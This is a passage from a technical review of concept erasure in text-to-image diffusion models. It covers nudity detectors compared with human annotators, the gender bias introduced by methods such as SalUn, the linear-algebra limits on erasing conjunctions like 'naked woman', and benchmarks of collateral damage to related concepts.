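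Kim, Lee and colleagues report a result that makes such a check worthwhile. After erasure with STEREO, a method designed to resist attacks that recover the erased concept, NudeNet found one female breast, no female genitals and 15 male genitals. They describe the people this model draws as degraded and barely recognisable. The model may still draw male genitals in particular, but false alarms on distorted bodies seem at least as likely.

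### Comparing the detector with people

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) had five students label 20,000 images as nude or not nude. The students had consented to seeing nudity. Ten models each generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts from the nudity part of the Six-CD benchmark.

The study also used two detectors, on 200 prompts with 20 images each. One was NudeNet. The other, Open-NSFW2, gives the whole picture a single score and doesn't identify body parts. For the unedited model and three erasure methods, the shares of images counted as nude were as follows:

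| Model | Annotators | Open-NSFW2 | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90% | 85% | 68% |
| UCE | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Receler | 33% | 17% | 6% |
| ESD | 24% | 13% | 5% |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, which supports Komaei Koma and colleagues' conclusion that the human results closely match the automated ones, but the levels are far apart. For the unedited model, the share of images NudeNet flagged was about three quarters of the share the annotators flagged. After ESD, it was less than a quarter. If the gap comes from nudity that NudeNet missed, $r$ falls after erasure, and NudeNet's results overstate how well the methods work. UCE reduced nudity by 75% according to NudeNet but by only 45% according to the annotators.

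The comparison is imperfect because human annotation and automatic detection used different sets of prompts. The result also depends on which NudeNet labels count as nudity. A rule with no male labels, like the one Kim, Lee and colleagues use, would miss many naked men whom an annotator would notice.

Komaei Koma and colleagues used different detectors for training and testing, which is a useful precaution. Their technique uses NudeNet to find the random starting points that most often lead to nudity, then concentrates training on those. A model trained this way could learn to avoid what NudeNet recognises while still drawing nudity. With Receler as the base method, NudeNet flagged only 2.6% of the resulting images, while the annotators flagged 22%. With ESD the two rates were close, at 2.3% and 2.8%, so training against the detector doesn't always cause such a mismatch.

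The annotators didn't record anyone's sex, so the study can't show whether NudeNet misses more men than women. A study of that question would ask annotators to mark each visible person as apparently female, apparently male or unclear, and to record separately what is exposed. Several people would label each image without knowing which model made it, and the researchers would report how often the labels agreed. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report agreement. The images should also include men and women in swimwear or with bare arms and legs, to measure how often people and detectors mistake ordinary skin for nudity.

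With those labels, researchers could measure NudeNet's accuracy for each sex before and after erasure. They could also count how often it assigns a body part to the wrong sex, which they couldn't do with labels that only mark images as nude or not.

### Bodies and images that don't fit the labels

NudeNet assigns a sex to each body part rather than to the person, which makes counting difficult when someone's body doesn't have the usual combination of parts. A transgender woman with breasts and a penis could add to both the female and the male count. NudeNet could detect a male breast and female genitals on a transgender man who has had chest surgery. For an androgynous person with a bare chest, the label may depend on the hair, the face, or how the artist shaded the body. An annotator can mark these cases as unclear, but NudeNet has no such label for breasts or genitals.

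People may disagree about whether nude statues and paintings count as nudity. A marble statue of a naked man shows male genitals, but someone who wants to block pornography may be happy to keep it. This matters for I2P because many of its prompts ask for paintings or other art. If male nudity appears in classical statues more often than female nudity does, a rule that excludes statues will lower the male count more. Researchers should report artworks separately, or at least tell annotators how to treat them.

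Pictures of several people are difficult because NudeNet's list of detections doesn't record which parts belong to the same person. Two female breasts and one set of male genitals could come from a naked couple or from one person. The list also doesn't show whether someone whose exposed parts disappeared was clothed or left out of the picture. If an edit is meant to remove a woman's nudity and leave the man beside her unchanged, the female count falls to zero in either case.

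## When erasing nudity also removes women

If a model mostly associates nudity with women, trying to remove nudity can also remove clothed women. In 2022, before ESD and UCE existed, OpenAI described a form of this problem that arose when it filtered the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2.

### Filtering the training data of DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company used classifiers to remove sexual and violent images from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The company set the classifiers to miss as few of these images as possible. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

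To test the filters, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier model, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data generated men almost exclusively. The captions shifted in the same direction but much less, with "woman" becoming 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, there would be about 48 uses of "woman" for every 52 of "man" afterward. That change seems too small to explain why female CEOs almost disappeared, so the filter may have affected some kinds of pictures much more than others, or training may have amplified the imbalance.

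OpenAI suggested that the original dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) supports the second explanation, though it tested different classifiers. Two of the three wrongly flagged paintings of women significantly more often than paintings of men.

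OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image $x$ came from the full dataset or the filtered one, then weighted each image by

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{full}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset therefore counted 0.8/0.2 = 4 times in training. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company later loosened its filters, which also reduced the bias against generating women.

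### Fewer women after erasure

Wei, Li and Marculescu (2024), in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning*, found a similar side effect in concept erasure. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the balance of women and men in images from prompts that didn't specify gender. Some of these prompts named one of 153 occupations.

The usual bias score for two groups is the difference between their shares of the images:

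$$\text{bias} = |p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}}|$$

A score of 0 means equal numbers of men and women, and 1 means everyone is the same sex. Scoring each occupation separately matters because a model that drew every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man could look balanced overall.

On the neutral prompts, the unedited model had a bias of 0.10, or a split of 55 to 45. Bias rose to 0.36 with EraseDiff and to 0.72 with SalUn, which is equivalent to about 86 men and 14 women in a set of 100 people. UCE left the bias almost unchanged, at 0.09.

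The way UCE works may explain the difference. SalUn and EraseDiff fine-tune the model on example images, so they can learn any pattern in those images. UCE uses no images, and it affects a prompt for "a person" only to the extent that its embedding overlaps with that of "nudity".

### How sex becomes a sign of unsafety

SalUn needs a forget set of unsafe images and a retain set of safe ones. It uses the forget set to find the weights most involved in generating the target, then retrains them so that the target prompt produces safe content. The retain set is meant to preserve everything else.

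Wei and colleagues found that the people in SalUn's forget set were 98% female, while those in its retain set were 69% male. The forget set came from the prompt "a nude person", which doesn't specify sex, so Stable Diffusion's bias determined who appeared in it. As a result, the two sets differed in sex as well as clothing.

A simple calculation shows how strong this unintended signal is. Suppose the sets are the same size and everyone in them is recognisably female or male. The chance that a picture of a woman comes from the forget set is then

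$$P(\text{forget}\mid\text{woman}) = \frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.31} \approx 76\%$$

The probability that a picture of a man is unsafe is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.69), or about 3%. Labeling every picture of a woman unsafe and every picture of a man safe, regardless of clothing, would sort 83.5% of the pictures correctly.

Clothing is a better guide, but the training doesn't restrict the model to using clothing alone. Making the model less likely to draw naked women can also make it less likely to draw any women, and the retain set has relatively few clothed women to counteract this. The forget set also contains very few naked men, which could contribute to the weaker removal of male nudity.

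### Changing the mix of training images

As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose replacing "a nude person" with two prompts, "a nude woman" and "a nude man", and choosing how many images to generate from each. They search for the best mix with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next mix to try. This saves time because each trial requires a new round of unlearning.

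A forget set with equal numbers of women and men isn't necessarily best. If it were used with the original retain set, a picture of a woman would still have a 62% chance of coming from the forget set, compared with 42% for a picture of a man. Sex would stop indicating which set a picture came from only if both sets had the same proportion of women. Two ways to match them would be to make the forget set 31% female, like the retain set, or to add clothed women to the retain set.

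The new mix reduced SalUn's bias from 0.72 to 0.11, almost the level of the unedited model. However, the share of unsafe images rose from 2.17% to 2.95%, or about 8 more per 1,000. The earlier share may have been low partly because the model rarely generated women, and therefore rarely generated naked women. If so, generating more women would raise the share somewhat even if each woman was no more likely to be naked. Checking this would require comparing the share of unsafe images among pictures of women before and after the change.

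This remedy splits the training data by sex but puts nude women and nude men in the same forget set, so SalUn erases both. It can't remove one and keep the other, and it doesn't show whether erasing "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate targets would work better than erasing "nudity".

### A smaller shift in a second benchmark

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, also test whether erasure changes the balance between women and men. They don't count people. Instead, they generate images from sets of three prompts that differ only in the subject, such as "a person", "a man" and "a woman" walking down a street with an umbrella. Their score compares the neutral image with the other two:

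$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{sim}(x_i^{\text{person}}, x_i^{\text{man}}) - \text{sim}(x_i^{\text{person}}, x_i^{\text{woman}})\big]$$

A positive score means that the neutral images look more like the images of men. The benchmark uses 15 sets of prompts, with ten images per prompt, and measures similarity in two ways. CLIP compares what the images show, while the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares their patterns of light and dark. For the erasure of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were as follows:

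| Model | Bias by CLIP | Bias by SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| UCE | 0.006 | 0.044 |
| ESD | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| MACE | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| CA | 0.011 | 0.062 |

All four methods moved the neutral images slightly towards men when measured with CLIP, while UCE and ESD moved them towards women when measured with SSIM. A fifth method, Forget-Me-Not, reduced the bias on both measures, but it was applied to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had a different initial bias.

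These results are only weak evidence about nudity, because each score averages seven erased concepts, including violence, hate and self-harm as well as sexual content. ESD also had a higher CLIP score after erasing everyday objects (0.014) than after erasing unsafe content (0.007), so at least some of its shift is unrelated to nudity. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia suggest that more fine-tuning leads to a larger shift, which would fit UCE's small change, since UCE does no fine-tuning.

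The benchmark doesn't include SalUn or EraseDiff, the two methods with large increases on neutral prompts in the occupation study. Its scores can't be compared directly with that study's, because a small difference in average similarity may hide obvious changes in individual pictures. In one of the benchmark's examples, after ESD had erased "cat", a neutral prompt about two people riding an elephant produced a picture that looked clearly more like the picture of men.

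### When the person disappears

A bias score compares women with men among the people a model draws, but an edited model may draw no recognisable person at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues designed a test for this. They call harmless things that often appear with the target and should survive its erasure "co-occurring associated retained concepts", or CARE. For nudity, they test the concept "person".

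Their prompts ask for portraits, such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". CLIP then compares each image with the word "person" and the names of 80 everyday objects. The CARE score is the share of images for which "person" is the best match. Because the result could depend on CLIP, they repeated the test with SigLIP, another network that relates images to text:

| Model | CARE score with CLIP | CARE score with SigLIP |
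|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.28 |

STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder to resist adversarial prompts, had the worst results with CLIP. Kim, Lee and colleagues say the ranking stays consistent when SigLIP is used instead, but their results contradict this. With SigLIP, AdvUnlearn moves from second worst to best, ahead of even the unedited model, and STEREO ties with UCE.

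Human annotators provide better support for the CLIP version. Across three erased concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style and a fish called a tench), their counts correlated with the CARE scores at 0.905. The main exception was STEREO, which degraded people but left them recognizable to the annotators. The conclusion that some methods damage images of people is therefore safer than the exact ranking. The test also doesn't record anyone's sex, so it can't show whether women disappear more often than men.

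The words used for preservation can greatly affect whether a model still generates people. In a separate experiment, Kim, Lee and colleagues changed the harmless words that STEREO uses during training, then ran a person detector on the images it generated for the prompt "A person". The detection rate was 0.44 with a list of object names, 0.64 with the single word "person", and 0.92 with "figure". Adding the obvious word to the retained concepts may therefore not be enough.

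Their own method, ReCARE, chooses the words automatically. It takes the 50 words that CLIP matches best to each of its pictures of nude people and keeps the 100 most frequent. For each word's embedding $e_t$, it calculates how much remains after removing the part that points in the direction of the target's embedding $e_c$:

$$r(e_t) = \|e_t(I - e_c e_c^T)\|_2$$

Words close to "nudity", such as "naked", have small values, and words that have little to do with it have large ones. ReCARE sorts the words into six groups, drops the groups with the lowest and highest average values, and removes any remaining words that are too close to the target. It usually keeps 40 to 70 words. During training, one loss keeps the model's noise predictions for these words close to the original ones, while another moves the predictions for "nudity" and related adversarial embeddings away from the target.

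Without word filtering, the CARE score fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and the success rate of an attack that learns a new embedding for nudity rose from 11% to 27%. Carefully selecting the retained words therefore improved both preservation and removal. Since the selected words come from pictures of mostly nude women, they may protect women better than a generic list would, but the CARE score doesn't measure that.

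### Losing the rest of the body

An edited model may still draw people but avoid showing harmless parts of the body, such as feet. Chen and colleagues measure this with the genital ratio difference (GRD), which is the erasure proportion for sensitive parts minus the proportion for other parts:

$$\text{GRD} = \text{EP}_{\text{sensitive}} - \text{EP}_{\text{other}}$$

The sensitive group contains breasts, genitals and buttocks, and the other group contains parts such as feet, armpits and bellies. A positive score means the method mainly removes sensitive parts. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 12.0 percentage points at its medium setting but only 3.8 at its strongest, so stronger steering was less selective. ESD-x scored 10.3, UCE 3.4 and ESD-u −0.3.

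SalUn had the lowest score, −6.4, meaning it removed a larger share of feet, armpits and bellies than of breasts, genitals and buttocks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the unsafe images it trains on, which they say lead the model to associate the whole human body with nudity. The explanation for its gender bias is similar. Skin, body shape and sex all differ between the forget set and ordinary pictures, and SalUn can suppress any of them along with nudity.

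But a low GRD isn't always a fault. Putting a coat on a naked person hides the belly and armpits as well as the breasts, and most users would consider that a good result. Like other NudeNet counts, the score can't distinguish between dressing people and no longer drawing them. AdvUnlearn, by contrast, had one of the best scores, 10.1, which suggests that its pictures still contained people with visible feet, bellies or armpits. That is hard to reconcile with its CLIP-based CARE score of 0.36, although the two tests used different prompts and possibly different training settings.

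### Damage to scenes without nudity

Erasing nudity can also affect pictures without people. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog", some of the edited models left out an object or mixed up the colours.

They measured this ability, called composition, with T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. They also took the 200 I2P prompts most relevant to nudity and had a language model rewrite them without it, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A visual question-answering model then checked whether the images matched the rewritten prompts. The last two columns below give the change in score relative to the unedited model:

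| Method | Nudity removed | Composition | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.0% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% |
| ResAlign, milder version | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that stronger erasure generally worsens composition. The trade-off isn't strict, because the milder version of ResAlign removed all detected nudity with much less damage than SalUn, and MACE did worse than UCE on all three measures. UCE's average score rose slightly, but its score for the relative positions of objects fell by 22%, while its score for shapes rose by 16%. On GenEval, another benchmark, the success rate for pictures of two objects fell from 35% to 27% with UCE and to 3.5% with SalUn.

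FID barely reflected some of this damage. MACE's FID on COCO was 18.8, compared with 17.9 for the unedited model, but its score on the rewritten prompts fell by more than a third. Of these tests, those prompts are the most similar to ordinary requests for people. Separate results for "a man" and "a woman" would show whether the loss is greater for women.

SalUn and EraseDiff, which had the largest increases in gender bias, also badly damaged image composition. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that SalUn often produced repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, while EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the centre regardless of the prompt. If that figure usually looks male, general damage could produce a high bias score even without a specific association between women and nudity. But general damage alone can't easily explain why changing the mix of nude women and men in SalUn's training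 images reduced its bias from 0.72 to 0.11.

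## Why a conjunction is hard to erase alone

To avoid damaging the model's images of ordinary women, someone could erase "naked woman" instead of "nudity" while preserving "woman", "man" and "naked man". "Naked woman" is a conjunction, a concept that needs two attributes at once, but the model should still be able to generate naked men and clothed women, who each have one of those attributes. This overlap can make the task impossible for an edit like UCE, which replaces one matrix with another.

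### What a matrix can't separate

Suppose the text encoder embeds a phrase by adding a vector for each word, with $n$ for "naked", $w$ for "woman" and $m$ for "man". "Naked woman" is then $n+w$, "naked man" is $n+m$, and a clothed woman or man is $w$ or $m$. Let $\Delta$ be the change that an edit makes to a key or value matrix, so that $\Delta x$ is the change in the output for an embedding $x$.

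1. If the output for "man" stays the same, $\Delta m = 0$.
2. If the output for "naked man" stays the same, $\Delta(n+m) = \Delta n + \Delta m = 0$, and therefore $\Delta n = 0$.
3. If the output for "woman" stays the same, $\Delta w = 0$.
4. It follows that $\Delta(n+w) = \Delta n + \Delta w = 0$, so the edit hasn't changed "naked woman" either.

Allowing small changes to the retained phrases doesn't help much. Since $n+w = (n+m) - m + w$, the change to "naked woman" is at most the sum of the changes to "naked man", "man" and "woman". Moving "naked woman" by some distance therefore moves at least one of the other three by at least a third of that distance.

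The edit can work if it gives up one of the three. Giving up "naked man" means removing $n$, which is the usual erasure of nudity. Giving up "woman" means removing $w$, so women disappear whether or not they are dressed. Giving up "man" means removing the output for $n$ while keeping the output for $n+m$ the same. The output for $m$ then has to gain what $n$ lost, so a request for a man produces a naked man.

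The argument applies to trained edits as well as closed-form ones. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* that fine-tuning the cross-attention layers amounts to adding linear modules to them. Assuming that the embeddings of retained concepts form bell-shaped clusters, they also estimate the expected squared change in the outputs for those concepts. The estimate includes a term that grows with the squared size of the edit, so stronger erasure tends to do more damage.

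### A worked example

The following numbers illustrate the geometry and aren't measurements of Stable Diffusion. Let the original matrix be the identity, so that each output equals its input, and let $n$, $w$ and $m$ be perpendicular and of length 1. Scale every phrase to length 1 as well. Apply the UCE formula with a destination of zero, no preserved set and a regularisation weight of 0.1. With the target $c = (n+w)/\sqrt{2}$, the edit becomes

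$$Wx = x - \frac{c^T x}{1.1}\,c$$

The output for "naked woman" shrinks to a length of 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.09. "Clothed woman" has an overlap of 0.71 with the target, and its output becomes $0.55w - 0.45n$, with a length of 0.71. "Naked man" has an overlap of 0.5 and keeps a length of 0.87, while "clothed man" has no overlap and keeps its full length of 1.00. In this example, erasing "naked woman" damages "clothed woman" more than "naked man".

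Adding the three retained phrases to the preserved set gives these lengths:

| Weight on preserved phrases | Naked woman | Clothed woman | Naked man | Clothed man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As the weight rises, the target comes back along with the phrases that the edit is supposed to protect.

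Using "woman" as the destination instead of zero reduces the harm to clothed women. The clothed woman keeps all of $w$, and her output only moves away from nakedness, which may just give her more clothing. But the naked man still loses 45% of his $n$. Something similar may have happened on SDXL, where replacing "nude woman" with "woman with clothes" seemed to remove some male nudity too.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove a general version of this side effect. When UCE edits a single target, it changes the output for a preserved concept by at least a certain fraction of the change to the target. That fraction depends on how closely the two concepts align after accounting for the whole preserved set. In the example without a preserved set, the fractions are the overlaps, 0.71 for the clothed woman and 0.5 for the naked man.

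*Closed Form Concept Erasure* (2026) proposes Double Projection, which allows only changes that leave the preserved embeddings' outputs exactly as they were. The paper's supplement shows that this method can erase a single target exactly, provided the target isn't a combination of the preserved embeddings. In the additive example, the target is such a combination, so the method would change nothing.

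*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) takes a softer approach and adjusts the direction to be removed. It collects the value vectors $b_1, \dots, b_M$ of retained concepts and replaces the target's value vector $t$ with

$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} b_j b_j^T + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

which gives less weight to whatever the target shares with those concepts. Applied to the example with $\gamma$ = 0.033, this lowers the direction's overlap with the clothed woman from 0.71 to 0.36 and with the naked man from 0.50 to 0.43. The overlap with the clothed man goes from zero to −0.28. The compromise is better, but the conflict remains.

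### What a real text encoder adds

The proof depends on the embeddings adding up exactly. In a real model they don't, because Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder mixes information between words. A word's position in the prompt also matters, as the Double Projection supplement notes. "Naked woman" may therefore have a component that no combination of the other three phrases can reproduce.

An edit could use that component to recognise the target. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this when it restricts edits to directions that don't affect retained concepts. The researchers assume that concepts aren't exact combinations of one another, which they say is generally true because concepts are diverse and the embedding space has many dimensions. This assumption is plausible for Snoopy and Hello Kitty, but less obviously so for four phrases built from the same few words.

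UCE also erases very little when the extra component is small. Let $r$ be the component's length when the whole embedding has length 1. In the example, if UCE preserves the other three phrases with a very large weight, the output left for "naked woman" has length $1/(1+10r^2)$, which is 0.91 for $r$ = 0.1, 0.53 for $r$ = 0.3 and 0.29 for $r$ = 0.5.

Double Projection would erase the target completely for any $r$ above zero, but the smaller the component, the stronger the matrix's response to it must be. With $r$ = 0.1, an unlisted phrase that extends 0.05 in the same direction would receive half the change meant for the target. The three listed phrases would be protected, but a phrase like "a woman in a sheer dress" might be altered.

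Adding phrases to the retain set leaves fewer directions in which the edit can act. Li and colleagues found that with a large retain set, methods of this type have to approximate, and the retained concepts degrade. SPEED therefore drops from the set the concepts that an unconstrained erasure would barely affect. In the additive example, "man" is such a concept, but it is the only one of the three that can absorb the change once the edit has to leave "woman" and "naked man" unchanged.

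Word order also makes the conjunction hard to erase. CLIP's text encoder computes each word's embedding from only that word and the words before it, so the embedding of "naked" is identical in "a naked woman" and "a naked man". Only the embeddings of "woman" and whatever follows it can encode the conjunction. When a target has several words, Gandikota and colleagues edit only the last token, which here would be "woman" preceded by "naked".

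The Double Projection supplement shows how this rule can fail. When UCE replaced "golf ball" with "sphere", it changed only "ball", so the model treated the prompt as something like "golf sphere". A classifier still recognised golf balls in 12% of the images. Editing every word reduced that to 2%. For "naked woman", however, editing every word would include "naked", which has exactly the same embedding in a prompt for a naked man.

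None of these papers measures the extra component for "naked woman". Anyone with the text encoder could measure it by approximating the phrase's embeddings as closely as possible with those of the other three phrases and calculating the difference.

### What a threshold makes possible

A nonlinear edit can separate the four phrases even if their embeddings add up exactly. In the example, their overlaps with the target are 1 for the naked woman, 0.71 for the clothed woman, 0.5 for the naked man and 0 for the clothed man. A gate that applies the edit only when the overlap exceeds 0.85 would erase the naked woman and leave the other three unchanged. A matrix can't apply a cut-off like this because the change it makes is proportional to the overlap.

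Lee and colleagues' method, CPE, uses a learned gate of this kind. Ideally the gate would equal one for the target and zero for everything else, but they consider this infeasible. The gate has to compare a prompt's words with each other, because a single word can be misleading. In their example, to erase Bill Clinton while keeping Bill Murray, the gate must not react to "Bill" alone. "Naked woman" is harder, since both words also appear in phrases the gate should ignore.

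*Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a gate to the image's internal representation instead, so it can change one region of a picture and leave the rest unchanged. That could help when a naked woman and a man appear together. A sparse autoencoder could also work if one of its features responded to naked women but not to clothed women or naked men.

With a gate, the difficulty becomes detecting the target concept. The gate may open too easily and erase women in swimwear along with naked women, or open too rarely and miss paraphrased prompts. Lee and colleagues note that the gate's nonlinearity can itself make an erasure too narrow, so they train CPE against adversarial embeddings.

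### Damage to close neighbours

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, measured the harm to a target's closest relatives, a problem they call adjacency. They erased three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. For each target, they compared average image features to find the five most similar classes, then used a classifier to test whether the edited model could still draw them. Averaged over the nine targets, the results were:

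| Method | Target removed | Neighbours still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 21% |
| Receler | 100% | 2% |
| UCE | 99% | 45% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92% | 2% |
| SPM | 70% | 78% |
| CA | 63% | 69% |

The two methods that kept most of the target's neighbours, CA and SPM (which adds small adapters to the model), also left much of the target in place. Erasure did less damage to more distant concepts. In a separate test with ten unrelated objects, such as a church and a parachute, images of the untargeted objects were recognisable 88% of the time before erasure, and still 66% of the time after ESD and 64% after Receler.

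The damage to neighbouring concepts increased with their similarity to the target. By a CLIP-based measure, ESD and Forget-Me-Not began to fail on neighbours that were 78% similar, Receler at 80% and SPM above 90%. The targets didn't include people, and nobody has measured the similarity between "woman" and "naked woman" in this way.

The classifiers may also be stricter than human viewers. Thakral and colleagues asked 40 people to judge removal and retention, and combined the two judgments into a score out of 100. Forget-Me-Not scored 43 with these participants but never more than 14 with the classifiers. Receler scored close to zero with both.

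However, a concept can be erased with little damage to its neighbours. The same paper's method, FADE, trains small modules with an explicit penalty for changing the neighbours. It removed almost all of each target and kept 93% of the neighbours recognisable. But the result may not carry over to conjunctions, because a clothed woman is a naked woman without the nakedness, whereas no single attribute separates a cocker spaniel from a Welsh springer spaniel.

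### Parents, children and shared attributes

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested concepts that contain other concepts. Its benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), arranges 79 everyday objects under 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. Its 5,056 prompts describe each object with up to three attributes (size, colour and material), as in "a small red wooden car". Each model generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 in total.

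In one test they erased a category and then asked for its members. After the erasure of "vehicle", for example, they requested cars and red cars, and CLIP judged whether the pictures still showed a vehicle. The shares that did were as follows for six of the categories:

| Erased category | Unedited | UCE | ESD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Animal | 93% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
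| Furniture | 97% | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| Food | 94% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 63% | 66% | 59% |
| Indoor | 86% | 62% | 62% | 57% |

Erasing the parent barely affected most of its children. Erasing an object worked much better against its variants, cutting the share of images that still showed the object from 93% to 30% with UCE and to 23% with RECE, as measured with CLIP. This is probably because "red car" contains the word "car", while "car" doesn't contain "vehicle". "Naked man" doesn't contain "nudity" either, so erasing the general word may miss some of the narrower phrases, although "naked man" and "nudity" are much closer in meaning than "car" and "vehicle".

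Erasure also made the model worse at drawing the concepts it was meant to retain. Images of them were correct 92% of the time before erasure, 67% with UCE, and between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the target. In one example, erasing "red car" turned a red bus white. In another, the model could no longer draw a blue chair after any of the four methods shown was used to erase "blue couch". This matches the pattern in which erasing "naked woman" also erases "naked man", but these are single examples, and the benchmark doesn't include people.

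Saha and colleagues also tried erasing all 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch". When they erased the variants in a single edit, the model still drew couches for the prompt "a couch". Erasing them one after another was more effective, and in the published example, models edited with UCE and SPM stopped drawing couches. Repeated narrow erasures can therefore add up to a broad one, which is a risk for anyone who plans to erase several kinds of naked women but keep women in general.

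Erasing an object can also shift its attribute to another object. Saha and colleagues checked whether prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant" produced a blue plant after "couch" was erased. The other object showed the wrong attribute in 35% of images from the unedited model, 52% from UCE and 57% to 61% from the remaining methods. Similarly, if an edit weakened "woman" more than "naked" in the prompt "a naked woman and a man", the model could draw the man naked.

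*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou et al., 2026) traces both failures to a single subtraction that ignores how the prompt's words relate. Its extension of Semantic Surgery looks words up in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to determine, for example, that a poodle is a mammal. It also checks whole compounds, so that erasing mammals doesn't affect a baseball bat. During the early steps of generation, it then adjusts the embeddings to keep each surviving attribute attached to its noun. On SEE, this reduced the rate at which erased categories reappeared from 29.5% to 10.0% and roughly halved attribute leakage.

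### Removing a cat in one style

The closest published test of erasing a conjunction uses paintings. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, start from combinations that are harmful only as a whole, such as children drinking wine, where both children and wine should remain available. To measure the damage to the parts, they erased 100 pairs of an object and a style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, such as a cat in sketch style. They then tested cats in other styles, sketches of other objects, and pictures that shared neither part with the target. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object or the style:

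| Method | Object, when it was in the target | Object, nothing shared | Style, when it was in the target | Style, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CoGFD | 94% | 95% | 92% | 98% |
| SalUn | 92% | 91% | 43% | 89% |
| UCE | 87% | 90% | 73% | 86% |
| CA | 81% | 86% | 72% | 88% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69% | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| ESD | 48% | 80% | 41% | 83% |

ESD damaged both the style and the object, while SalUn mostly damaged the style and Forget-Me-Not mostly the object. If the same happened with "naked woman", one method might stop the model from drawing naked people, and another might stop it from drawing women. UCE preserved more than one might expect from the additive argument, probably because a picture can stay recognisable after a moderate change to the keys and values.

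Nie and colleagues continued each erasure until the classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target. Erasing nudity does not require such a strict test. A request for a naked woman can safely produce a clothed one, so an edit has to remove only one of the two attributes, which should preserve the other better.

CoGFD, the paper's own method, came closest to removing the combination alone. It fine-tunes the model to change its noise predictions for the whole phrase while keeping those for the separate words close to the original. It does this only for the early steps of generation, when the main shapes form. In a separate trial, this reduced the CLIP score for the erased combinations from 33.1 to 22.4 and the score for their parts from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter of the steps instead barely erased the combinations, leaving their score at 31.0.

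## Separating related concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can apply a threshold, which a matrix edit cannot, and it acts on the image as the model generates it rather than on the prompt. In principle, it could suppress a combination of two concepts without suppressing either concept on its own. Whether it does depends on what its features respond to, which depends on how researchers train it.

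### How SAeUron works

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, attached each autoencoder to the output of one cross-attention block in the U-Net. To choose the blocks, they disabled them one at a time and compared the effects. Disabling up.1.1 degraded objects the most, while disabling up.1.2 almost entirely removed the artistic style. They therefore trained one autoencoder on up.1.1 to erase objects and another on up.1.2 to erase styles.

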